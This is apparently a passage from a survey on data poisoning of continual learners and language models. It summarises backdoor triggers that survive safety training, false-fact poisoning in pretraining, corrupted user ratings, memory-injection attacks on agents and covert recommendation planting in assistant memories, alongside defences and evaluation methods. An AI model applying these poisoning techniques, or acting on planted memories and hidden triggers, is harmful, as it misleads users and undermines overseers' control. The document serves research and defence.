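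Souly and colleagues discuss earlier work with similar results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that triggers for gibberish survived safety training, while triggers for harmful answers mostly did not. This may be because safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests and few examples relevant to gibberish. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, so the results for Pythia and Llama may understate the risk for the largest models.

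A method that reduces forgetting could also make removal harder, as replay did in the language-model test described earlier.

### False facts compete with true ones

An attacker may want to change what a model tells everybody, without any trigger. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on many restatements of 52 facts. They replaced a share of the true statements with plausible false ones, for example that the capital of France is Marseille. To see which version a model preferred, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

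$$\Delta = \log p(\text{true answer}) - \log p(\text{false answer})$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the model prefers the false answer. The table summarizes the answers the models actually wrote. Roughly 30% of them matched neither the true nor the false version, and the last column gives the estimated share of false answers among the rest.

| False statements in the training data | False answers | False share of clear answers |
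|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 10% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 43% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | about 80–90% |

(The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show it only at 90% and above.)

The share of false answers roughly followed the share of false statements. The number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. But when half the statements were false, the models trained on thousands of false statements and still gave more true answers than false ones. A fixed number of false documents is therefore unlikely to be enough here, probably because true statements about a fact directly contradict the false ones.

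The percentages refer only to statements about the 52 facts, because the training data contained nothing else. In an ordinary web crawl, an attacker's false statements could hardly outnumber the true ones about the capital of France, but they might outnumber those about a small company or an event from last week. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to protect a familiar fact, because common and concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones at the same dose.

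Models often preferred the true answer at one saved checkpoint after another, then switched to the false one within a short stretch of training. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens. An owner who checks only the model's answers could therefore see little change for several updates and then a sudden one.

Churina and colleagues replaced some of the poisoned model's internal activity with that of a clean copy, which restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of the cases where poisoning had flipped it. The poisoning therefore hadn't destroyed everything the model needed to answer correctly. The experiments don't show whether later training on clean text would also restore the true answers.

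### Ratings that change the answers for everyone

Companies also train models on users' ratings. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an early study of poisoned ratings, assumed an attacker who could insert complete pairs of preferred and rejected answers into the rating data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with much less access, an ordinary user who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers, and who always approved the false ones.

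In the main tests, this user supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. For invented animals, the share of false choices rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%. A model that guessed would choose the false statement 50% of the time, so the 51% may show only that the model had lost its preference for the true one. The financial news result is stronger evidence that the model had learned the false information.

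The number of false ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't cancel the attack. In a real service, some users would probably ask about the same news and approve a true answer. The experiment included no such users, so it may overstate what one person could do.

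The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For invented animals and financial news, the model kept giving its original answers with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of the answers contained the planted claim. The attack was more effective with insecure code. After the attacker approved code that switches off a standard security check, 60% of the model's own solutions contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model towards something it already does than to make it accept a new fact.

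The training method also mattered. The main tests used one that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report rates of 11% for false choices and 5% for false written answers. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% in the main tests, though the researchers call the effects comparable.

The paper also describes the changes as persistent. They are in the model's parameters and would affect every user, but the experiment didn't include a later round of honest ratings, so we don't know how long they would last.

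Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a public chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. In its statement, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't explain how Tay learned. Some of the messages only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning. The case is therefore poor evidence about training on user feedback, though it does show that a company can badly misjudge how the public will treat a chatbot.

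### False records in a shared memory

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Some agents save a record of each task and later retrieve the most similar records as worked examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS conference, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user who can't edit this memory sends misleading requests that make the agent itself save false records. The agent may then answer a later question about one patient with another patient's data.

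In each setting, the researchers tested nine pairs, such as two patients or two products. The table gives the average share of attack requests that produced a false record and the share of later questions to which the agent gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

| Agent's task | Model | False records saved | Later questions misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
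| Records of medicines | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Apart from the exam questions, where accuracy fell by 10 points, the agents performed almost as well as before on unrelated requests.

The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory, or if the attacker gets into the victim's account. It also depends on what else is in the memory, because the agent retrieves only three to five records at a time and honest records can crowd out false ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% with patient records but hardly changed in the shopping test. They suggest that the false patient records are harder to retrieve because questions about patients are short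 and look alike.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argue that the original test conditions were too favorable to the attacker. They repeated the attack on an agent for health records, using one pair of patients and 50 different wordings. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. Llama still accepted almost all the false records but followed the correct ones.

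The drop is striking for only six records. The two honest records about the victim may matter most, because the honest requests in the original experiments never mentioned the victim. If so, an agent that has already handled a patient's records correctly would be much harder to mislead than one dealing with a new patient.

The comparison is uneven, however. Sunil and colleagues' attacker normally made two attack requests, while the original attacker made 15, most of them in several versions. The agent in the later study also picked records by how closely their spelling, rather than their meaning, matched the question. Doubling the number of attack requests made no significant difference, but raising it to 15 might have.

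### Personal memories and delayed effects

Giving every user a separate memory stops an attacker from writing to it directly, but an assistant also processes web pages, links and files from other people. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that such material could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about a user. An assistant could then use these facts in a later session, after the page they came from was gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which an attacker can get text into an agent's memory.

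Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant recommendations in the memories of people's AI assistants. Many were behind buttons for summarizing a page and included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reports that the results varied between assistants and over time but doesn't give a success rate, so the findings don't show that memory poisoning often changes what people buy.

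An agent can also copy the content of a false memory into new entries. For example, it might act on a false instruction and then save a record of what it did, and that record would remain if the original entry were deleted. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, measures this copying separately from how long the original entry lasts.

A test of one step can miss an attack because the effect may come much later. In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against an agent with memory. Slow drift and triggered backdoors could escape tests that checked each step separately and show up only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded.

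The article doesn't report how often this happened, and the sequences were simulations, so they don't show how common such attacks are in practice. The mechanism is still plausible, because Kloft and Laskov's attacker moved a filter in much the same way, using requests that each stayed within the filter's limits.

### What carries over from image classifiers

As in other models, a planted trigger can leave a language model's ordinary performance intact. After poisoning and further clean training, Pythia's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the original model's. The clean training also weakened the triggers, as it did standard backdoors in photograph classifiers when the attacker controlled only the data.

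The effect of timing is less consistent. Poisoning the first task did the most harm in Pawlak and colleagues' image streams, whereas the effect of poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning mostly wore off. But Llama was already capable when fine-tuning began, while the image model was still learning basic features. Poisoning a language model's early pretraining would be a closer comparison.

Attacks that force forgetting are harder to transfer to language models. BrainWash relied on changing every pixel by a small amount, and text has no direct equivalent because replacing a word is a visible change. Churina and colleagues overwrote particular facts, but they used false statements about those same facts. These experiments don't show whether innocent-looking text on one subject could make a language model lose its knowledge of another.

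The evidence on long sequences is also limited. BadGCL's backdoor in graph networks survived up to 34 clean tasks, but the Pythia and Llama experiments followed a poisoned stage with a single stretch of clean training. Apart from the replay test, these experiments provide little evidence of how methods such as EWC would affect a planted error in a language model. The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and many deployed models are far larger. Souly and colleagues' results give no reason to expect a larger model to need more poison, but how long the poison would last in a larger model is much less certain.

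## Detecting a poisoned update and undoing it

Cleaning each batch of data before training on it may not keep poison out of a model. Most cleaning methods assume that most of the batch is clean, and Pawlak and colleagues point out that this may not be true when one supplier provides a whole task. Suppose a task has 1,000 images and the supplier has blurred all 500 in half of the classes. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of the images removes at most 50 blurred ones, and every image left in the affected classes is still blurred.

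Other methods compare new data with a trusted set. Validation images that arrive with the new data may be poisoned too, and trusted images of old classes don't show what a new class should look like. Pawlak and colleagues therefore test the trained model instead of the data.

### Save, test and roll back

Their scheme adds a check to every task:

1. The owner saves the model's parameters.
2. The model trains on the new task as usual.
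3. A detector measures how much the training changed the model.
4. If the change is too large, the owner restores the saved parameters and skips the task.

The detector uses activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces for an image. It averages them over the task's images, once with the old parameters and once with the new ones. For layer $l$, the shift is

$$d_l = \|\bar{a}_l^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_l^{\,\text{before}}\|$$

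The detector then adds up the shifts from layer to layer and measures the angle at which the running total rises. If a plot places the layers one unit apart, the angle between the first layer and the last, $L$, satisfies

$$\tan(\text{angle}) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L} d_l$$

so a larger angle just means a larger average shift per layer, leaving out the first layer.

The owner sets the threshold by training several times, with different random seeds, on one early task that is presumably clean. The simplest threshold is the largest angle from these runs. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification also restores an earlier model, but it compares successive tasks with each other.

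### How many alarms are real

Pawlak and colleagues write that 8% of the tasks in their test were poisoned. With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector classified 92.3% of tasks correctly and caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted a whole task. For bait attacks, which corrupt half of the classes, it classified 86.2% of tasks correctly and caught 60% of the attacks.

If all these figures referred to the same mix of tasks, the detector would catch 6.4 of the 8 fully corrupted tasks in every 100. To classify 92.3 of the 100 correctly, it would also have to pass 85.9 of the 92 clean tasks. It would wrongly flag the other 6.1, so only about half of its alarms would be real. For bait, the same calculation gives 4.8 real alarms and 10.6 false ones, so only about a third would be real.

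The paper's appendix rules this out. It reports that the detector passed 97.8% of the clean tasks, and the totals fit a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones:

$$\frac{44+16}{65} = 92.3\% \qquad \frac{44+12}{65} = 86.2\%$$

There was therefore one false alarm in 45 clean tasks, and about 31% of the tasks were poisoned. This also makes more sense, because the false-alarm rate on clean tasks shouldn't depend on which attack the researchers used on the poisoned ones.

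The table gives the results for all five thresholds in the appendix. Some of the counts are calculated from the totals. The last column applies the same detection rates to a stream in which 8% of tasks are poisoned. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the clean angles.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Full corruption caught | Bait caught | Real alarms, full / bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
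| Largest angle plus interquartile range | 0 of 45 | 80% | 20% | No false alarms seen |
| Largest angle | 1 of 45 | 80% | 60% | 76% / 70% |
| 90th percentile | 1 of 45 | 85% | 70% | 77% / 73% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 4 of 45 | 95% | 70% | 48% / 41% |
| 75th percentile | 9 of 45 | 95% | 80% | 29% / 26% |

These percentages are rough, because one false alarm in 45 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%. At that rate, only about a third of the alarms would be real, even with the largest angle as the threshold. The clean tasks were also similar to each other, since all the tasks came from CIFAR-100. An honest supplier whose pictures looked very different could easily set off the alarm.

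### What an alarm costs

A false alarm leads the owner to discard the update from a clean task. In a class-incremental stream, the model then never learns that task's classes unless the owner keeps the data and trains on it again.

Pawlak and colleagues' accuracy figures for learning without forgetting (LwF) show how large this loss is. Overall accuracy is an average over tasks, so a discarded task counts as zero. The last column below assumes that the other tasks keep their accuracy from a clean run.

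| Stream and attack | No attack | Poisoned task kept | Task discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full corruption | 60.5% | 57.8% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-10, bait | 60.5% | 46.0% | about 50% |
| CIFAR-100, full corruption | 48.8% | 39.1% | about 39% |
| CIFAR-100, bait | 48.8% | 39.9% | about 39% |

On CIFAR-100, discarding an honest task by mistake would lower average accuracy about as much as either attack. Rolling back after a correct alarm would protect the older tasks but would not raise the average. On CIFAR-10, rollback helps against bait but does more harm than full corruption. Accuracy after a real rollback would probably be somewhat higher than these estimates, because training on one fewer task would cause less forgetting of the others. Still, rollback makes most sense if the owner can get a clean replacement for the discarded task.

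### Drowning out a faint mark

Pawlak and colleagues didn't test the detector on backdoors, and it would probably miss most of them. If 1% of a task's images carry a trigger, those images contribute only 1% of the average activations.

In *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, Umer and Polikar propose a defence that leaves the poisoned images in the training data. The attacker's mark on these images is too faint for people to notice, which also makes it a weak signal. The model's owner therefore adds decoy images with a random, clearly visible pattern, which is meant to overpower the attacker's mark so that the model classifies even marked images correctly.

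The faint frame on the rotated digits, for example, brightened its pixels by 0.03. A white pattern over the same black pixels would be about 33 times as strong.

Umer and Polikar tested the defence with methods that replay stored or generated images, on streams made from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report that the defence made the models considerably more robust. The owner doesn't need to know which task or class the attacker is targeting, or the mark's shape, size or position. The defence doesn't try to detect poison, so it doesn't discard honest tasks by mistake.

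The owner has to assume that the attacker's mark is faint. A decoy can't be much stronger than a bright square, so an attacker who knew about the defence could switch to a visible trigger. People would be more likely to notice it, but visible triggers also lasted longer in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments. The decoy doesn't help if the attacker blurs whole classes or adds noise that makes the model forget, because these attacks don't use a mark.

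### Cleaning each class separately

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* reports that both of its attacks evaded two defences designed for models that no longer change. The defences were SentiNet, which looks for suspicious regions in an input image, and I-BAU, which retrains a model to ignore triggers.

Lin and colleagues combine cleaning with their expanding network, which adds a small expert module to a large frozen network for each task. Their method has three stages:

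1. For each class, the method sorts the images into two groups by the features that the frozen network extracts. Images that share a trigger tend to have similar features, so it sets the tighter group aside as suspicious. It usually keeps the whole class if the groups are similar in size.
2. The new expert trains on the remaining images for five passes. Whichever expert is most confident about a suspicious image then gives it a new label. If the image passes a consistency test, it joins the others for a final pass.
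3. At test time, the method compares an image's features with the average for each class and uses the expert that learned the closest class.

The consistency test compares gradients, but this amounts to comparing features. For an image $x$ with proposed label $y$, the gradient for that label's output weights is

$$\nabla_{w_y}\mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,h(x)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the label and $h(x)$ is the input to the output layer. The test measures the angle between this gradient and a reference gradient for the class. Both have a negative multiplier in front, which doesn't affect the angle between them. The paper acknowledges this cancellation, so the gradients add no evidence of their own.

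The researchers poisoned 5% of the data in every task and tried three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The attack success rate was between 0.07% and 1.2%, and accuracy on ordinary images was at most 2.3 points lower than without poison. Each result comes from a single run, and the method made six passes over the data while the competing methods were set to make one.

A separate test on CIFAR-100, repeated three times, measured the effect of removing parts of the defense. Without the cleaning and relabeling, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.08% to 27.5%. Without the experts, it was still only 0.10%, but forgetting cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 35%.

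The value of relabeling is less clear. Leaving it out made no real difference to accuracy in this test, but adding it in another test raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. One possible reason for the difference is that the tighter group can also be the larger one, so the method then sets aside most of a clean class and has to recover it later. The two tests may also have chosen experts differently.

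A much simpler check may explain part of the low success rates. Before sorting the images, the method flags any whose label doesn't belong to the current task. The attacker apparently used one false label throughout the stream, and that class belongs to only one task, so the check would flag the poisoned images in every other task. An attacker who chose false labels from the current task's classes would avoid this check.

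The method adds about 500,000 parameters per task, so the network grew from 86.2 million to 91.1 million over ten tasks. The owner also needs a suitable pretrained network and must store class averages and reference gradients. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design poison whose features resemble those of clean images. Bait is also a problem, because if every image in a class is blurred, there is no clean group to keep.

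### Small leaks over many updates

Even a good filter may let a little poison through at each update, and these small amounts can add up. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, call this backdoor leakage. They studied federated learning, where a server combines participants' updates without seeing their data. With only 3% of participants malicious, every existing defence they compared eventually failed on a dataset of handwritten characters. The attack success rate approached 100% within 12,000 training rounds, even though the data didn't change.

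Stopping training early can help. When 3% of participants were malicious, the model reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. But when 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor faster than the real task. Wang and colleagues therefore filter out suspicious participants first and then stop early.

Shadow learning uses two models. The main model trains continually on everyone's updates and may learn the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, trains only on updates that pass the filter, and stops training early. If the main model assigns an image to the attacker's target class, the system uses the shadow model's prediction instead. Otherwise, it uses the main model's prediction.

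The server filters participants by comparing the average features they report for images of the target class. Wang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if poisoned features differ enough from clean ones, the filter can reduce a malicious share of $\alpha$ to the order of $\alpha^3$.

With shadow learning, the attack success rate on the handwritten characters was 0.7% with 15% malicious participants and 5.0% with 45%, while all competing defences ended above 98%. On CIFAR-10, the rates for shadow learning were 1.4% and 18.7%. The defence was somewhat weaker when participants had different kinds of handwriting data, with attack success rates between 3% and 11%. A more private version, in which participants reported one average across all classes, failed in this test, with rates of 57% to 74%.

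The server must know or work out the target class, though the method still worked when the researchers narrowed it down only to nine of ten candidates. The method also requires that fewer than half of the participants in any round be malicious. The researchers note that, unlike in continual learning, their model only has to do well on current data. The shadow model needs new clean examples of the target class each time it restarts, and in a class-incremental stream without stored examples, there may be none left.

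### Supplier records and limits

An owner could also limit how much any one supplier contributes. Wang and colleagues tested a related measure that capped the size of each participant's update and added noise. It failed under long training, with attack success rates of 100% on the handwritten characters and 91% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

A limit on each supplier's share of the data would not stop most backdoors either. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, poisoning 1% of a single task's training data was enough to implant one, and 250 poisoned documents were enough for the language models described earlier.

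The same kind of limit should work much better against bait, which did little damage unless about 90% or more of the images in the affected classes were corrupted. If no supplier provided more than half of any class, one malicious supplier couldn't reach that level. The limit has to apply to each class, because bait can work with a small share of the whole stream. This evidence is indirect, since Pawlak and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images but didn't test a limit on suppliers. An attacker could also get around the limit by posing as several suppliers.

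Provenance records, which show who supplied each example, can help correct false labels. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, combine several models with techniques for estimating the right label from those supplied by unreliable contributors. Their method doesn't have to find the trigger or identify the attacker, but it needs more than one contributor. Because it works by correcting labels, it doesn't help against an attacker who leaves them unchanged.

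Provenance records would also show an owner which earlier updates to suspect if a supplier turned out to be malicious. By then, however, the damage may be hard to undo. If the owner discovered after Task 20 that a supplier had poisoned Task 4, restoring the model from before Task 4 would also erase what it had learned from the 16 later tasks. The owner could retrain it on those tasks only if they had kept the data.

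### What each defence assumes

| Defence | Main assumption | Attacks it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Save, test and roll back | One early task is clean, and honest tasks cause similar shifts | Backdoors in a small share of the images |
| Visible decoy | The attacker's mark is faint | Strong marks, forced forgetting and general decline |
| Expanding network with cleaning | Poison forms a tight group within a class | Corruption of whole classes |
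| Shadow learning | Most participants are honest and still have the target class | Forced forgetting and general decline |
| Contributor-aware labels | Several contributors, and false labels to correct | Clean-label attacks |
| Limit per supplier and class | Suppliers are truly separate | Backdoors that need few examples |

Attacks that force forgetting have received the least attention. An expanding network limits them by freezing its old experts, but poisoned class averages could still send old images to the wrong expert. Rollback might catch BrainWash's noise if the noise changes the model enough to set off the detector. But the BrainWash attacker could use their copy of the model to estimate the detector's angle and keep the noise just below the threshold.

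## How to test whether a continual learning method resists poisoning

Researchers usually judge a continual learning method by its average accuracy after the last task and by how much it forgot along the way. Both numbers come from a matrix. Let $A_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after the model has learned task $t$. For a stream of $T$ tasks, the average accuracy (ACC) and the backward transfer (BWT) are

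$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{T,i} \qquad\qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,i} - A_{i,i}\right)$$

Neither number reveals a backdoor. In the invented example below, an attacker adds marked images with a false label to Task 2, and the other three tasks are clean. The first five result columns give accuracy on ordinary test images. The last gives the share of marked Task 1 images that the model assigns to the attacker's label. All figures are percentages.

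| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Marked images misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 96 | | | | 96.0 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 93 | 95 | | | 94.0 | 98 |
| Task 3 | 91 | 92 | 94 | | 92.3 | 95 |
| Task 4 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 92.0 | 93 |

The final average is 92.0% and backward transfer is $(-6-4-2)/3 = -4.0$. Suppose the same method scores 92.5% and −3.7 on clean data. An owner would attribute such a small difference to chance, even though the attacker can now misdirect 93% of Task 1 images by adding the mark.

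An average can also hide forced forgetting. Final scores of 72, 97, 99 and 100 average 92% too. In a stream of 20 tasks, the score on one old task can fall 40 points while the average falls only 2. A test should therefore report the whole matrix, or at least the task whose score fell the most.

### State what the attacker can do

Published attacks assume very different attackers. Pawlak and colleagues compared seven attacks, including their own:

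| Attack | Scenario | Data access | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | Task-incremental | Several tasks | No |
| Li and Ditzler | Task-incremental | Several tasks | Yes |
| *PACOL*, Li and Ditzler's follow-up | Task- and domain-incremental | Several tasks | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Task-incremental | Several tasks | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Task-incremental | One task | No |
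| Abbasi and colleagues | Task-incremental | One task | Yes |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Class-incremental | One task | No |

Only the entries for Li and Ditzler and for Han and colleagues match. If a method withstands one of these attacks but not another, the difference may be due more to the attacker's access than to the method.

The table's categories are also rough. Kang and colleagues poisoned every task in their main experiments, so "one task" presumably means that their attacker needs only the current task's data at any time. The *PACOL* experiments also included an attacker without access to the victim's model, but the table lists only the attacker with access.

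Some attackers don't fit these categories. Sharshar and colleagues studied an insider who chooses which stored examples the model replays but alters no data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* describes one attacker who changes the code for the training loss and another who controls the training of a single task. A complete threat model should therefore state what the attacker can change, in which tasks, whether they can also mark inputs at test time, and what they know about the model and its defences.

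These differences already limit which attacks researchers can compare. When Li and colleagues tested BadGCL, the graph backdoor, they left out the blind task backdoor because it has to interfere during every task. Restricting it to the first task would have severely weakened it, and giving it more access than the other attacks would have been unfair.

A shared test could avoid this choice by defining several levels of access and ranking attacks only within a level. At the lowest level, the attacker might be a supplier who can alter the data for one task but can't see the model. Higher levels could give the attacker access to more tasks, then a copy of the model, then control of one task's training. Each method's result would include the lowest level at which an attack succeeded.

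### Count the poison in three ways

If task $t$ has $n_t$ examples and the attacker poisons a share $r_t$ of them, the poisoned share of the whole stream is

$$r_{\text{stream}} = \frac{\sum_t n_t\, r_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

If 1% of the data in one of five equal tasks is poisoned, then 0.2% of the whole stream is poisoned. Papers may report either figure as the poison rate. Abbasi and colleagues use the share of the stream when they vary the amount of poison in BrainWash, so their "20%" means they poisoned every image in one of five tasks, and poisoning 10% of that task counts as 2%.

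The table converts rates from three papers that used CIFAR-100. The image counts assume that the researchers trained on all 50,000 training images.

| Experiment | Reported rate | Poisoned images | Share of each poisoned task | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainWash, whole last task | 20% | 10,000 | 100% | 20% |
| BrainWash, part of last task | 2% | 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Bait, Pawlak and colleagues | 5% | 2,500 | 50% | 5% |
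| Backdoors, Lin and colleagues | 5% | 2,500 | 5% | 5% |

The last two experiments each use 2,500 poisoned images and report a poisoning rate of 5%. But the bait attacker corrupts half of one task, while the backdoor attacker poisons one image in twenty throughout the stream. A filter that assumes most of each class is clean could work against the backdoor attack but would fail against the bait attack.

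Even the poisoned share of the stream can be ambiguous. In another BrainWash experiment, with 20 tasks, Abbasi and colleagues poison the tenth task and report a rate of 10%, because they count only the ten tasks so far. Counting all 20 would make it 5%.

A paper should report the number of poisoned examples, their share of each poisoned task and their share of the full stream. The number matters as well as the shares because language models, for example, seem to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents to learn a trigger. For replay methods, it also helps to report how many poisoned examples entered the memory and how often the model trained on them.

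A poison rate doesn't describe every attack. For the replay insider, the rate is zero, and the relevant limit is how much the replayed mix of classes may differ from the mix in memory. Sharshar and colleagues suggest describing attacks by their budget, visibility and impact, and note that researchers rarely report all three together. Visibility could include the size of the pixel changes, the number of false labels, and whether accuracy on the new task falls enough to notice.

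### Measure harm against a clean run

Backward transfer compares a model with its own earlier scores, which the poison may already have lowered. A better comparison is with a second model that trains on the same stream without poison. Let $A^{\text{clean}}$ and $A^{\text{pois}}$ be the two accuracy matrices, both measured on ordinary test images, and let $k$ be the poisoned task. The effect on earlier tasks, measured after task $t$, is

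$$E_t = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<k}\left(A^{\text{pois}}_{t,i} - A^{\text{clean}}_{t,i}\right), \qquad t \ge k$$

Negative values mean harm. The effect on the model's ability to learn future tasks is

$$F = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i>k}\left(A^{\text{pois}}_{i,i} - A^{\text{clean}}_{i,i}\right)$$

This second formula uses the accuracy on each task just after the model learns it. Pawlak and colleagues instead compared accuracy on future tasks at the end of the stream, which reflects both poor learning and later forgetting. Reporting both measures would separate the effects of poor learning from those of forgetting.

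The timing of the measurement can change the result a great deal. Blurring a whole task of Tiny ImageNet left accuracy on earlier tasks 18.6 points below the clean model's just after the poisoned task, but only 10.5 points below it at the end. The gap narrowed because the clean model's accuracy on those tasks fell faster, from 39.8% to 23.0%, while the poisoned model's fell from 21.2% to 12.5%.

Delayed damage can also appear in later tasks. In another attack on the same stream, the researchers applied five kinds of corruption to half of the classes in the task. Just afterwards, accuracy on earlier tasks was exactly the same as in the clean run, but by the end of the stream, accuracy on later tasks was 6.7 points lower. A test that checked only old tasks, or stopped after the poisoned update, would have missed this damage.

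Backdoors need a separate measurement on marked images alone, without the unmarked ones that some early studies mixed in. Let $S_{t,i}$ be the attack success rate on task $i$ after the model has learned task $t$:

$$S_{t,i} = \frac{\text{marked images from task } i \text{ that receive the attacker's label}}{\text{all marked images from task } i}$$

Both counts should leave out images that belong to the attacker's chosen class, since a model can give them that label without a backdoor. If task $k$ is the last poisoned one, $S_{k+n,i}$ is the success rate after $n$ clean updates. In the invented example, the rate falls from 98% to 93% after two clean updates.

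Li and colleagues call such a fall backdoor forgetting and define it as the first success rate minus the later one. A paper should also report the first rate, because a backdoor that never worked would have a forgetting score of zero.

Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. For BadGCL, Li and colleagues measured it after each task, on marked inputs from the poisoned task only. Lin and colleagues measured it once, at the end, and averaged it over all the tasks. A backdoor that always worked on the poisoned task and never on the nine others would score 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second. Reporting $S_{t,i}$ for every task avoids this problem.

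### Separate the poison from the mark

A backdoor test needs at least three results. Testing a clean model on ordinary images shows how well the method normally works. Testing a poisoned model on ordinary images shows whether the poison has side effects, and testing it on images marked with the trigger shows whether the trigger works.

A fourth result comes from running the clean model on marked images, which needs no extra training. A mark can sometimes cause errors without poisoning, for example if it covers the object or acts as an adversarial pattern that also misleads ordinary networks. *Attack On Prompt* addresses this risk by adding a term to the attacker's loss that keeps the trigger from becoming adversarial noise. If a clean model gives the attacker's label to 60% of marked images and a poisoned model does so for 90%, the poison accounts for only 30 percentage points of the attack's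 success.

For attacks that alter many images without a trigger, the equivalent check is to train on images with random changes of the same size. In the BrainWash experiments, random changes alone caused a good deal of forgetting.

The clean and poisoned runs should also share their settings, task order and random seed. Tuning the penalty or learning rate separately for each run could hide or exaggerate the damage. The safest procedure is to choose the settings on clean data and then keep them fixed, which is probably what an owner unaware of an attack would do.

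### Vary the stream and the method

**Position and number of poisoned tasks.** Bait did by far the most harm when placed in the first task, while some backdoors spread more easily to later tasks than to earlier ones. A test should therefore poison the first, a middle and the last task in separate runs. It should also include runs with several poisoned tasks, especially for replay methods, because their memory may already contain poison from an earlier task.

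**Task order.** Li and colleagues tested BadGCL on a dataset of Reddit posts with two kinds of shuffling. When they kept the poisoned task first and shuffled only the clean ones, the attack's success rate in the class-incremental scenario averaged 95.6%, compared with 95.5% in the original order. When they shuffled all the tasks and poisoned whichever came first, it averaged 93.0%. It took both kinds of shuffling to show that the choice of poisoned task mattered slightly more than the order of the clean tasks after it.

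A test should use several regularization strengths, because a stronger penalty can reduce the harm to future tasks but increase the harm to past ones. It should also show how the result changes with buffer size, because a small buffer can lose clean counterexamples and a large one can hold more poison. Lin and colleagues allowed replay methods 500 stored images, while Pawlak and colleagues allowed 2,000.

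Robustness results should always appear beside accuracy on clean data. Pawlak and colleagues point out that poisoning has no effect on a model whose weights never change, so a model that learns nothing would pass every robustness test. GDumb, which trains a new network only on its stored examples, is a less extreme case. With 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, it lost only 0.9 points to the bait attack, but its accuracy without an attack was 20.4%. Ordinary training with the same memory size lost 3.7 points and still finished at 43.7%.

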